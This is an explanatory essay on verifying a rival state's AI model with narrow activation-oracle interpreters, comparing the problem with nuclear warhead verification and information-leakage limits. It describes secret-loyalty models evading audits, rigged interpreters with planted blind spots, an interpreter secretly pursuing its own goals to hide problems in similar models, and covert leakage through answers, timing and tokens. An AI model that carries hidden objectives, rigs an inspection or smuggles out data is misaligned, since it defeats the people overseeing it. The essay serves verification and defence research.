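# Narrow AI Interpreters for Inspecting a Rival's AI: What Limits on the Tool Do for Trust, and What They Cost

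## What does each side have to trust when an AI tool inspects a rival's model?

In arms control, verification means checking whether another party is keeping an agreement when its word is not enough. For most weapons, inspectors have done this by counting or measuring objects. For advanced AI, they may have to examine a neural network, the trained mathematical structure at the core of an AI system, to learn what goals the system has. These networks are too large for people to read unaided, so inspectors may need a second AI system to help. A narrow AI interpreter is such a system, deliberately limited in what it can do. No published work appears to address directly whether those limits make the tool easier for two rivals to trust, or how much it can still find. An answer has to draw on nuclear arms control, interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) and the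 debate over AI systems without goals.

Suppose state A, the host, has trained a powerful model, and state B, the inspector, wants to know whether that model has a hidden objective, an aim that shapes its behaviour but does not show in ordinary use. The interpreter is the AI tool that reads A's model, called the target model, and reports what it finds. In a real agreement, B would also have models, and A would inspect them. Rivals have usually carried out their own inspections. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reviews 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and finds that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

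B has reason to look inside the model, because questioning it and watching what it does may never reveal a well-hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained language models to favour one politician under narrow conditions and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who worked only from the outside could not tell these models from ordinary ones until they knew which politician was favoured, and even then they seldom detected the loyalty. The models were small and the audits modest, so a determined inspector might do better, but a state with something to hide would also put in more effort than two researchers did.

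### Weights, activations and the tool that reads them

A trained model consists of weights, billions of numbers fixed by training. When the model processes an input, it combines that input with the weights, layer after layer, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one input to the next. They may contain a trace of the model's goals, but neither the weights nor the activations come with labels showing what the numbers represent.

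A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers need to know which property they want to detect and have examples of it. B often doesn't know what the hidden objective is or what it looks like. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Researchers run the suspect model on a text, record its activations at one layer, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question in plain English, which the oracle answers in words.

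The researchers trained these oracles on about a million examples of ordinary tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a text or guessing the words before or after a passage. They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best other interpretability method named it 4% of the time. In another test, where a model silently followed a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles' training included no activations from models with secrets, so a general interpreter can find things it wasn't trained to find.

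Karvonen and colleagues made each oracle from a copy of the model it was to read. This method is awkward between rivals, a case their paper doesn't cover, because only A has the weights. If A makes the copy and trains it, B has to wonder what else A trained into it. If B does the training, A has to hand over the weights, which it most wanted to keep to itself.

The closest existing proposal tries to avoid the dilemma by having both sides build the tool. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sketch an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that two countries design together. It would test each country's models inside a data centre both trust and release only a non-sensitive result. They suggest that joint design could give both countries faith that the bot has no back door for leaking secrets and works well enough, but they warn that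 models capable enough for some such tasks may not be trustworthy. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors had an easier task because their methods rest on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Interpretability does not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

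### Four ways the tool can fail

A's main worry is that the interpreter, which has to see A's activations and perhaps its weights, could reveal what it sees in its answers. Secure hardware does not rule this out. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that runs language models inside sealed areas of a chip, which outside software cannot read, but they stress that a model can still reveal its private inputs through its outputs. Answers that look harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a host must consider what a rival may infer from stored data using future analytic systems as well as current ones. B also has to worry about its tests leaking to A. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that the inspector's tests may contain secrets (a test of knowledge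 about biological weapons may itself require some of that knowledge), and that a host who knows the tests in advance can train a model to pass them.

B's main worry is that A has rigged the tool. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call this a "verification backdoor", a hidden flaw that lets a state feign compliance. A rigged interpreter might perform well on every test B can devise and report "nothing found" only when it inspects A's real model. For ordinary software, a decent remedy is for both sides to read all the code. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran mutually inspected code on private data from several organisations. But an AI interpreter is a neural network, so B can have every byte of it and still not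 know what it will do. B wants an interpreter because it has this same problem with A's model.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) suggests that a blind spot can arise by accident. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the activations of models that hinted at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Oracles trained on a model with a particular secret became worse at naming that word, although they might have been expected to specialise in it. In the clearest case, they named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the ordinary model. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, even though the oracle did not output it. The effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints, and the experiment covered only one fairly small model and five words.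 Still, if such a specific gap can arise unintentionally, a state that wanted one could probably create it, and tests on other concepts might not reveal it. A, in turn, fears that any tool B helped to build might contain a back door for smuggling out secrets or a bias towards finding guilt.

The tool's ordinary errors can hurt either side, B if it misses a violation and A if it raises a false alarm. Activation oracles also give little sign of when they are guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) quotes the makers of one oracle as warning that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". It also cites work in which a language model's stated confidence carried almost no information about whether its answer was right, and reports the same problem in some oracles. Two governments could therefore end up arguing over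 a fluent answer that was only a guess.

The remaining possibility is that the tool pursues goals of its own. An interpreter capable enough to understand a frontier model might have acquired goals in training that neither state intended, and might slant its answers to serve them, for instance by hiding problems in a model with similar goals. Both states would then be misled. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which recent language models deceived without being instructed to. Those were general-purpose models making decisions in invented scenarios, a very different task from answering questions about activations. The simulations are therefore only weak evidence about interpreters, but they are enough reason not to rule out the risk.

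### The tool's aims and its maker's aims

A rigged tool and a scheming tool are easy to confuse because both may produce the same false "nothing found", but they call for different remedies. A bathroom scale has no goals, yet a dishonest manufacturer can set it to read five kilos light. Similarly, A could build an interpreter that has no goals and makes no plans, but gives the wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears.

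Some cases fall in between, such as a secret loyalty, which Lamerton and Roger define as one that makes a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or body. A tool with a secret loyalty would have something like an aim, but its maker would have put it there. For B, the practical question is where the false answer comes from. If it could arise from training without anyone intending it, a better training method may help. If A may have planted it, the method helps only when B can confirm that A used it.

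That distinction applies to each of the four limits that make an interpreter narrow. The builders can confine the tool to one task, such as detecting one agreed kind of hidden objective. They can use myopic training, which rewards each answer or step by itself and never for its later consequences. They can try to make the tool a non-agentic predictor, a system that has no goals and is trained only to estimate what is true. And they can allow it only a few possible answers.

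Researchers have already restricted an AI tool's answers in the laboratory. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an activation oracle that could answer only "evaluation" or "deployment" when asked which situation the model under study believed it was in. The researchers asked the question with the two words in each order and averaged the results, because the order could affect the answer. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) imagine a regulator and a business that agree on a model, its exact instructions and two permitted outputs, YES and NO, before the model reads the business's confidential code. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has checked the model for back doors.

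Arms control offers precedents for similar limits. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. They also note that the United States could share basic designs for early permissive action links, which block unauthorised nuclear detonation, partly because the devices were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets. In AI, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that relies on narrow-purpose verification hardware.

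Short-sighted training and the absence of goals affect only what the tool itself might aim to do, so A can still build in the wrong answer. Restricting the tool's answers limits leaks regardless of who causes them, since a single yes or no carries at most one bit of information, but that bit is enough to falsely clear a model. Confining the tool to one task is the limit most likely to help against a dishonest maker, because it may leave B with less behaviour to check.

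### Measuring what the limits cost

A tool that does less will usually find less, and B has to set that loss against whatever it gains in trust. Elementary probability gives a way to do so. Let d be the chance that an honest tool catches a violation, and let r be the inspector's probability that a guilty host has rigged it. If a rigged tool never catches its maker, then

effective detection = (1 − r) × d.

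Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow tool catches 60% of violations and that B thinks there is a 5% chance the tool is rigged. A broad tool, perhaps an AI agent that chooses its own tests, catches 90%, but B understands so little of how it works that B puts the chance of rigging at 50%. Suppose also that B initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A's model has a forbidden objective, and that either tool wrongly flags 5% of models that don't have one.

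| | Narrow tool | Broad tool |
|---|---|---|
| Honest detection, d | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Probability of rigging, r | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Effective detection | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Chance of guilt after a pass | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Chance of guilt after an alarm | 56% | 50% |

The last two rows are easiest to follow with a hypothetical 1,000 inspected models, 100 of them guilty. The narrow tool catches 57 of the guilty models and passes the other 43. It also passes 855 of the 900 innocent models, so 43 of the 898 models it passes are guilty, or 4.8%. The broad tool passes 910 models, of which 55 are guilty, or 6.0%.

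With these numbers, the weaker tool does slightly better, but the result depends heavily on r. If B's suspicion of the broad tool fell below about 37%, the broad tool would do better. Both d and r are also hard to measure. Researchers can estimate d only on models they have altered for the purpose, because nobody has a collection of real treaty violations to test on, and r depends on what B's government believes. The example leaves out tools that deceive of their own accord, which would lower detection further, and it assumes that A has presented the right model and that the chips running the tool are sound. It also gives both tools the same rate of false alarms, which probably favors the broad tool, since a tool that looks for more things has more chances to be wrong.

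Whether 4.8% is good enough is a political matter. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The formula also leaves out the host's fear of leaks, which can decide whether an inspection takes place at all. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that needed inspectors on the ground.

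## What did nuclear arms control learn about devices that both sides must trust?

Later nuclear treaties allowed on-site inspections, mainly to count missiles, submarines and bombers. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Its inspectors carried a neutron detector to confirm that an object was not nuclear. No strategic arms agreement has let inspectors measure the warheads themselves, according to *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

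One reason is that a measurement good enough to prove a warhead real also reveals much of its design. The radiation pattern a detector records depends on the warhead's isotopes, their amounts and their arrangement. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, warn that such details could help others build or improve weapons. The details could also let a rival model the host's warheads so precisely that the host loses confidence in its own deterrent. A state that opens an AI model to inspection has a similar worry, since activations that reveal a hidden objective may also show how the model does things that rival models can't.

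### A box with a red light and a green light

Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have tried to solve the problem with information barriers. These are closed systems that take a secret measurement, analyse it automatically and show only a result that both sides have agreed to release, typically a green light for a pass and a red one for a fail. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* traces the idea from a 1988 American design to a Russian system demonstrated at Sarov in 2009 and a Chinese one completed in 2011.

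Under the attribute method, the light shows whether an object has properties both sides expect of any warhead. The Russian system checked for plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms, and a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio below 0.1. Under the template method, the box compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead.

Attribute checks are easier to cheat than template checks. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that a host who knows the thresholds knows which deceptions will pass. The host could keep the warhead and present a can holding slightly more than 2 kilograms of suitable plutonium. Templates make such cheating much harder, but someone has to store the reference signature, which is secret, and someone has to establish that the reference warhead was genuine.

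With either method, both sides have to trust the box. The host must be sure that it leaks no secrets and does no harm (certification), and the inspector must be sure that the light gives the right result for the object (authentication). In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) consider either task fairly straightforward alone. Doing both at once is hard because a barrier that keeps the host's secrets from the inspector also withholds the evidence the inspector would normally use to check an instrument, starting with the raw data.

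Inspectors particularly fear a hidden switch that makes a device give accurate results on test samples and false ones in real use. *Trusted Processor*, a joint paper by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues from a Russian weapons institute and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, identifies two things a cheat needs, a mechanism that alters the result and a hidden channel to activate it. Inspectors can find a mechanism in the software by reading the program one processor instruction at a time, but they may never find one in the chip, because the documentation does not show what the manufacturer actually put there.

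Kryukov and colleagues therefore assumed that the chips might contain a switch, and tried to stop anyone from activating it. Their design puts the processor in a shielded housing, with sensors that reset it and destroy its data if they detect a suspicious signal or if someone opens the case. They rejected the common defence of drowning out stray signals with radio noise, because inspectors would distrust any extra transmitter.

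Shielding would not protect an AI interpreter in the same way. The tool has to read activations from A's model, so A could hide the activating signal in them. A nuclear host might similarly put an isotope in the container as a signal, but a nuclear inspector can at least read every instruction in the program that would have to respond to it.

### The Los Alamos procedure

Both host and inspector want to be the last to examine the device in private, and only one of them can be. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed a way round this in six steps:

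1. The two sides design the device together, and share as much of the building and testing as they can.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other to take home. Any spares go into storage under joint seal.
4. The inspector examines the take-home copy in its own laboratory, using any test it likes.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
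6. They use that copy to inspect the warhead.

The host gets the last private look, since it has already certified every copy. The inspector never opens the one that measures the warhead, but a host that rigs a copy runs the risk that the inspector will choose it for dissection. Kowitt and colleagues describe a mirror image of this scheme, in which the inspector supplies n copies and the host takes apart all but two. They put the chance that tampering escapes notice at

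2 / [n(n − 1)],

or about 2% for ten copies. That is the chance that two rigged copies happen to be the two survivors. A single rigged copy among ten would survive 20% of the time, so the host would also need a way to notice that the survivors differ.

Random selection catches a bad copy among good ones, but not a flaw that all the copies share. It is almost redundant for an interpreter's weights, because the two sides can compare checksums (short numbers computed from a file) and establish within minutes that all copies are identical. Any rigging would therefore be in the original and in every copy. B could take a copy home, test it for months and still miss a blind spot as narrow as the one in the oracles that were poor at naming a particular word. Random selection would be as useful for the chips that run the interpreter as it is for radiation detectors.

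Joint testing, however, should be easier for AI than for warheads. A realistic test of a warhead detector needs kilograms of plutonium, which belong to the host. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to imagine how an inspector could insert a test object without the host knowing which one it was. An inspector of AI can train models with known objectives and present them in random order. But the test depends on how well those models are disguised, since a rigged interpreter might still distinguish B's test models from A's real one.

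MacArthur and colleagues also drew up nearly identical design principles for each side. Both lists call for simplicity, minimal functionality, an open design, parts that people can fully inspect, and documentation complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. Neither side may include a black box, meaning any element that the other side does not fully understand. Every large neural network is a black box by that standard, even to the people who trained it, so a capable AI interpreter would break a rule that both sides want.

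The procedure assumes that both governments want the agreement to succeed. MacArthur and colleagues argue that a host has reason to be fair because it will be the inspector on the next visit and because either side can veto the design. They concede that earlier projects had only partly demonstrated joint development, and they knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a host could allow on its own site.

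In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom give a later account of working together. They began building an information barrier in 2007 and tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 2012. It could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory, but they had yet to settle how to interpret a pass or a fail on an unknown object in the field. A 2010 exercise, in which Norwegian inspectors visited a British site, had shown why that matters. For security reasons, the hosts would not discuss how they built the weapon containers or hand over plans of the facility, and the inspectors could not work out how somebody might fool the detector, a problem that even a perfect information barrier would not have solved.

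### Dividing the device between the two sides

Two sides that design equipment jointly must still decide who supplies it. Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, observe that project participants usually conclude the host must supply it, which makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult. They suggest that the inspector instead supply a device that is used only once. The host runs it on the warheads in the inspectors' presence, inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and locks in the results without yet disclosing them. The host then keeps the device and tests it for as long as it likes, destroying it if necessary. It releases the results only once it is convinced that the inspector has not rigged the device.

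In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024), Brotz, Polack and colleagues at Sandia divide the device into "red" and "black" sides. The red side processes the secret measurements and passes a non-sensitive result to a black side, which communicates with the users. The host provides the red hardware, so the host need not fear a hidden transmitter. The inspector provides the firmware, the program that runs on that hardware, so the inspector knows what the device computes. Each party also brings its own black side, so it receives the result on equipment it trusts.

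The same division could work for AI, with A supplying the chips and B the interpreter. But A would still have to certify the interpreter. Unlike with firmware, A could learn very little from the interpreter's weights about whether B had trained it to covertly leak secrets in its answers. A's risk would then depend largely on how much information those answers can carry.

### Simpler machines

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that thirty years of research had produced no viable system that both sides would accept. They blamed distrust of the electronics. Most developers, including Kütt and Glaser's own team, had praised simplicity but then built complicated machines. Their team's earlier prototype ran Linux on an 866-megahertz chip.

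Kütt and Glaser built their next prototype with an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a limited machine leaves little room for a hidden program. They also find it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a back door that would defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed.

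The machine records the energies of the gamma rays that reach its detector and sorts them into 12 broad bins. It then compares the counts with those of a template, using a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays from the object in bin i, Tᵢ is the number in the template, and the sum runs over all 12 bins. A high total means a poor match, and the two sides would negotiate the highest total that counts as a match. One measurement takes 262,144 gamma rays, or two to three minutes at the rate that Kütt and Glaser expect in an inspection. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and took another 150 measurements. The scores for the two sets were clearly separate. The sources were small laboratory samples, so the experiment showed that a primitive computer can make the comparison, but not how well 12 bins would expose a carefully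 built fake.

An AI inspector might apply the argument from age and choose an interpreter that an outsider published before the dispute began. That interpreter would probably not work on the model B wants to inspect, because each of the activation oracles described earlier was trained from a copy of the model it read. A would also have had years to train its model to evade a tool that everyone could study.

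Kowitt and colleagues went further than Kütt and Glaser by removing the computer. They point out that old computers still run stored software that somebody has to check, and that X-rays cannot resolve the features on modern chips. Their barrier consists of about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to test or X-ray individually, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal.

The device counts neutrons that have passed through an object and uses their time of flight to select two narrow energy ranges. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons in one of them. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness is placed in the beam to stop the inspector from working out the object's composition from the counts. Kowitt and colleagues tested only flat plates and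 have yet to try fakes that copy a warhead's materials but not its shape. They also acknowledge that someone could tamper with a component, and that changing what the device measures requires physically adjusting or rebuilding the circuit.

The Sandia project that takes hardware from one side and firmware from the other uses a more complex device to avoid that last problem. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, by Brotz, Polack and colleagues, proposes one device for many kinds of measurement, so that the two sides need not develop new checking procedures for each. The device uses a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, because an ordinary microprocessor has more surplus functions that an opponent could exploit.

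None of this has yet overturned Kütt and Glaser's verdict. In 2023, US officials told GAO that the technology for protecting secrets during warhead measurements was generally "still nascent", and that the most intrusive methods might need another five to ten years. New START expired in February 2026, and Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state. Some of the obstacles are diplomatic. GAO also heard that engineers cannot finish a device for treaty use until negotiators decide how inspectors will use it, and no treaty has yet required one.

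### Comparing objects without measuring them

An alternative is to avoid collecting the secret at all. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) borrows the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In the version of the standard illustration that Portside published, Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to show Bob that both contain the same number, X, without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets with 100 − X marbles in each. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, and then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both, whatever X is, so he learns nothing about X.

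Now suppose the cups really hold 30 and 40 marbles. Alice can fill the buckets with 70 and 60 and hope that Bob pairs each cup with the bucket she intends. Half the time he will pair them the other way and find 90 marbles in one bucket and 110 in the other. Because he makes a new random choice each round, she goes undetected for n rounds with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about 3% after five rounds.

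In the nuclear version, neutrons take the place of marbles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used detectors in which passing neutrons leave countable bubbles. Before the inspection, the host exposes the detectors to the opposite of the reference warhead's neutron image, so they start with more bubbles wherever the warhead would block more neutrons. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, as if nothing had stood in the beam, while a fake leaves a pattern. The inspector decides which detectors go with which object. The experiment used 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel instead of warheads, and it could confirm a matching arrangement and detect ones that differed significantly. Kowitt and colleagues note that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have since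 combined a protocol of this kind with deep learning.

Real measurements are noisier than those in the marble example, and inspectors can test many objects at once. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference warhead and prepares nine of the ten sets of detectors to match the fakes. The host escapes detection if the remaining set is randomly assigned to the reference warhead, which has a 1 in 10 chance of happening. If the host also has a 10% chance of passing when the sets don't match, its overall chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, which further rounds reduce.

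A panel at Sandia examined the proposal and concluded, in Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), that the comparisons show only that the objects match one another. A set of empty containers would also match. The inspector still needs a reference warhead that it has good independent reason to believe is real, such as one taken from a deployed missile.

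The panel also noted that a failed test exposes part of the secret image, so a host could lose secrets just because someone placed a warhead slightly out of line. Philippe and colleagues see this exposure as an advantage, because a host that cheats risks revealing its own design. The panel most strongly praised the inspector's last-minute choice, which works with any suitable detector and reduces how much the inspector has to trust the equipment.

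### An objective has no reference item

The arms-control literature does not cover hidden objectives in AI, so the comparison is an inference. A warhead from a deployed missile is a believable reference because a state that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defences. B could likewise ask for the model that A actually uses, and choose when A must produce it. Matching would be simpler than with warheads, because a checksum can show that two sets of weights are identical. But a match would show only that A had presented the right model, and the model in daily use may itself have the hidden objective.

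Cryptography could give B further assurance. Marleau and colleagues note that zero-knowledge methods can confirm the result of any computation, though they require a great deal of computing power. In principle, A could prove that it had run the agreed interpreter on the right model and that the answer was "nothing found", without showing B the model's weights. B would still not know whether that answer was correct.

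A model trained to have a forbidden objective would make a poor reference. Warheads of one type are built from the same blueprint and differ only within manufacturing tolerances, but two neural networks trained separately can have the same objective and very different weights and activations. A mismatch with the reference would therefore not show that A's model lacks the forbidden objective.

Attributes have a similar problem. Nuclear weapons contain kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as Yan and Glaser note, so a minimum mass is a meaningful test. No comparable law connects a hidden objective to a quantity an interpreter could measure. B also wants to establish that something is absent. The neutron detector in New START could do this because plutonium emits neutrons whether or not its owner wants it to.

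## How far does limiting the tool's answers protect secrets?

Nuclear inspectors accepted a red or green light because a fuller reading would have revealed the warhead's design. A could likewise let an AI interpreter read whatever it needs inside A's model, on the condition that it report only one of a few agreed answers. A would then know the maximum amount of information those answers could reveal, without having to understand how the tool works or trust its builder.

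### Counting the bits

Suppose the interpreter must pick each answer from a list of M possibilities, and B may ask n questions. B can then receive Mⁿ different sequences of answers, so the answers carry at most

log₂(Mⁿ) = n log₂ M bits.

A yes or no is worth at most 1 bit. Adding "inconclusive" to the list raises that to log₂ 3, or about 1.6.

Issa, Kamath and Wagner, in *An Operational Measure of Information Leakage*, measure a leak by how much it improves a spy's chance of guessing a secret, using whichever secret the leak helps with most. A leak of 10 bits makes a correct guess at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. An interpreter that gives n answers, each chosen from M options, can leak at most n log₂ M bits. To see why, imagine a second spy who never sees the answers, invents a sequence at random, and guesses from it as the first spy would. The invented sequence matches the real one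 with probability 1/Mⁿ, so the second spy succeeds at least 1/Mⁿ times as often as the first. Seeing the real answers therefore makes a correct guess at most Mⁿ times as likely, which corresponds to a leak of n log₂ M bits.

This argument holds for any interpreter, even one that B has rigged to leak. Issa and colleagues also show that the ceiling stays the same if the spy gets several guesses or only needs to come close. A tool that always gives the same answer to the same input reaches the ceiling if every answer on the list can occur, so A can't assume that the actual leak is smaller.

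Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, explain why A shouldn't rely on an average measure of leakage. If a secret is 800 bits long, one device might always show the first 101 bits, while another shows the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise nothing useful. Mutual information, the usual average measure, is almost the same for both. But the second device gives a spy at least a one in eight chance of guessing the entire secret, compared with one in 2⁶⁹⁹ for the first.

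A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, holds about 1.1 trillion bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers release at most 1,000 bits, about a billionth of that. At one yes-or-no question a second, B would need more than 35,000 years to copy the model. Free-text answers can release information much faster. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can carry about 17.2 bits. A single 500-token answer can therefore carry about 8,600 bits, more than eight times as much as the thousand yes-or-no answers.

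Even so, B would need about 130 million such answers to copy the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes confidentiality as protecting models, data and code, above all from theft. Even a loose limit works well against theft of a whole model, because copying one takes a large volume of output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips at full load could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding only a tenth of a bit in each token. An inspection would produce only a tiny fraction of that much text.

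### Short secrets and well-chosen questions

Many secrets contain far less information than a model. A spy could learn a 256-bit encryption key from 256 yes-or-no answers, or from 200 if a well-equipped intelligence agency then tried all 2⁵⁶ remaining candidates. Encryption keys are unlikely to turn up in a model's activations, but A's design choices might. Identifying which of a thousand known training methods A used takes about 10 bits. A single honest yes-or-no answer can reveal whether the model can perform some military task, and that may be what A most wants to hide.

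B could extract such secrets by asking an honest tool innocent-looking questions, or by rigging the tool. A rigged interpreter might answer correctly until a certain phrase appears in B's input, and from then on encode something it has read in its yes-or-no answers. The results would look ordinary to A. In both cases, the ceiling of n log₂ M limits how many bits B can learn in total but not which ones, and B will try to get the bits it values most.

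Choosing each question based on earlier answers helps B do that. Suppose A's secret is a number from 1 to 1,024, and B may ask only whether it exceeds some threshold. B can find the number in 10 questions by halving the range each time. If B has to write its questions down in advance, it needs all 1,023 thresholds, because if one were missing, B couldn't tell two neighbouring numbers apart. But the difference depends on which questions the rules allow. If B may ask for the number's binary digits, a fixed list of 10 questions works just as well.

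Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a general version of this. A long enough fixed list of questions can extract as much as an adaptive strategy, and the list never needs to be longer than the adaptive strategy's length multiplied by the number of different questions available. With no cap on length, both eventually extract the same maximum. Fixing the questions in advance therefore slows B down, but A still needs to cap their number. The proof assumes a device that keeps no memory of earlier questions, so the two sides would have to reset the interpreter after each one.

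### Setting a query budget

The natural cap is a query budget, which limits the total number of bits B may receive. The budget has to cover the whole life of the agreement, since B can store every answer and combine them later. Four inspections a year with 1,000 yes-or-no answers each would release at most 40,000 bits over ten years, about as much as two pages of plain text. Whether A can accept that depends on what those two pages might contain and on how many secrets its later models inherit from earlier ones.

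A can save most of this budget by having the system combine answers before releasing anything. Issa and colleagues show that further processing of a result can never increase the leak. The interpreter could therefore run a thousand tests inside a sealed system that releases only one overall pass or fail, leaking at most one bit, but B would no longer learn which test had failed.

Fixing the questions in advance brings back Harack's worry that a host could train its model to pass known tests. A can solve this by handing over a checksum of its model before B discloses the questions, so that any later change to the model would be noticed. A then checks the questions for attempts to learn about unrelated matters before the run begins. Because the questions are fixed, B can't follow up a suspicious answer.

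Someone also has to count the tool's answers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes audits inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip. Each participant verifies the enclave for itself, so nobody has to rely on another party's verdict or a central service. But the verification depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip, and the guarantees fail if those numbers leak. A state might not accept that risk if the manufacturer is in its rival's territory.

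Cankaya and colleagues avoid needing a processor that both sides trust by placing passive splitters on the optical fibres. Each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check what has gone out. An interpreter with two possible answers would need even less equipment. It could give each answer by switching on one of two lamps, and A could count the flashes.

### Answers that nobody planned

In the formula, M has to count every outcome B can observe, including those not on the agreed list. A yes-or-no tool that sometimes refuses to answer and sometimes crashes has four possible outcomes, so each response can reveal up to 2 bits. If B can also distinguish a thousand response times, that rises to log₂ 4,000, or about 12 bits. A budget of 1,000 answers could then reveal up to about 12,000 bits.

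Engineers call such routes side channels, and they are common in real systems. Issa and colleagues cite an attack on a remote-login program that sent each keystroke as the user typed it. The timing between keystrokes cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, which means it leaked about 8 bits.

Chatbots have a similar weakness because they send replies in pieces. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between them. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded encrypted traffic from 28 language models and trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 unrelated ones. They estimate that, for 17 of the models, a spy could identify 5% to 20% of such conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. In their tests, padding the replies, sending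 tokens in batches and injecting dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. An interpreter that gives one-word answers of equal length leaks nothing through their size, but it may still take longer to answer about some models than others.

Response speed can also reveal what other people have asked. Many AI services save time by reusing work from earlier requests, so a fast reply suggests that someone has already sent similar text. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) defends against this partly with a "Privacy Odometer", a running record that distinguishes users who are probing the system from ordinary users. An inspection could keep a similar record, but it would be harder to interpret because inspectors are supposed to probe the system.

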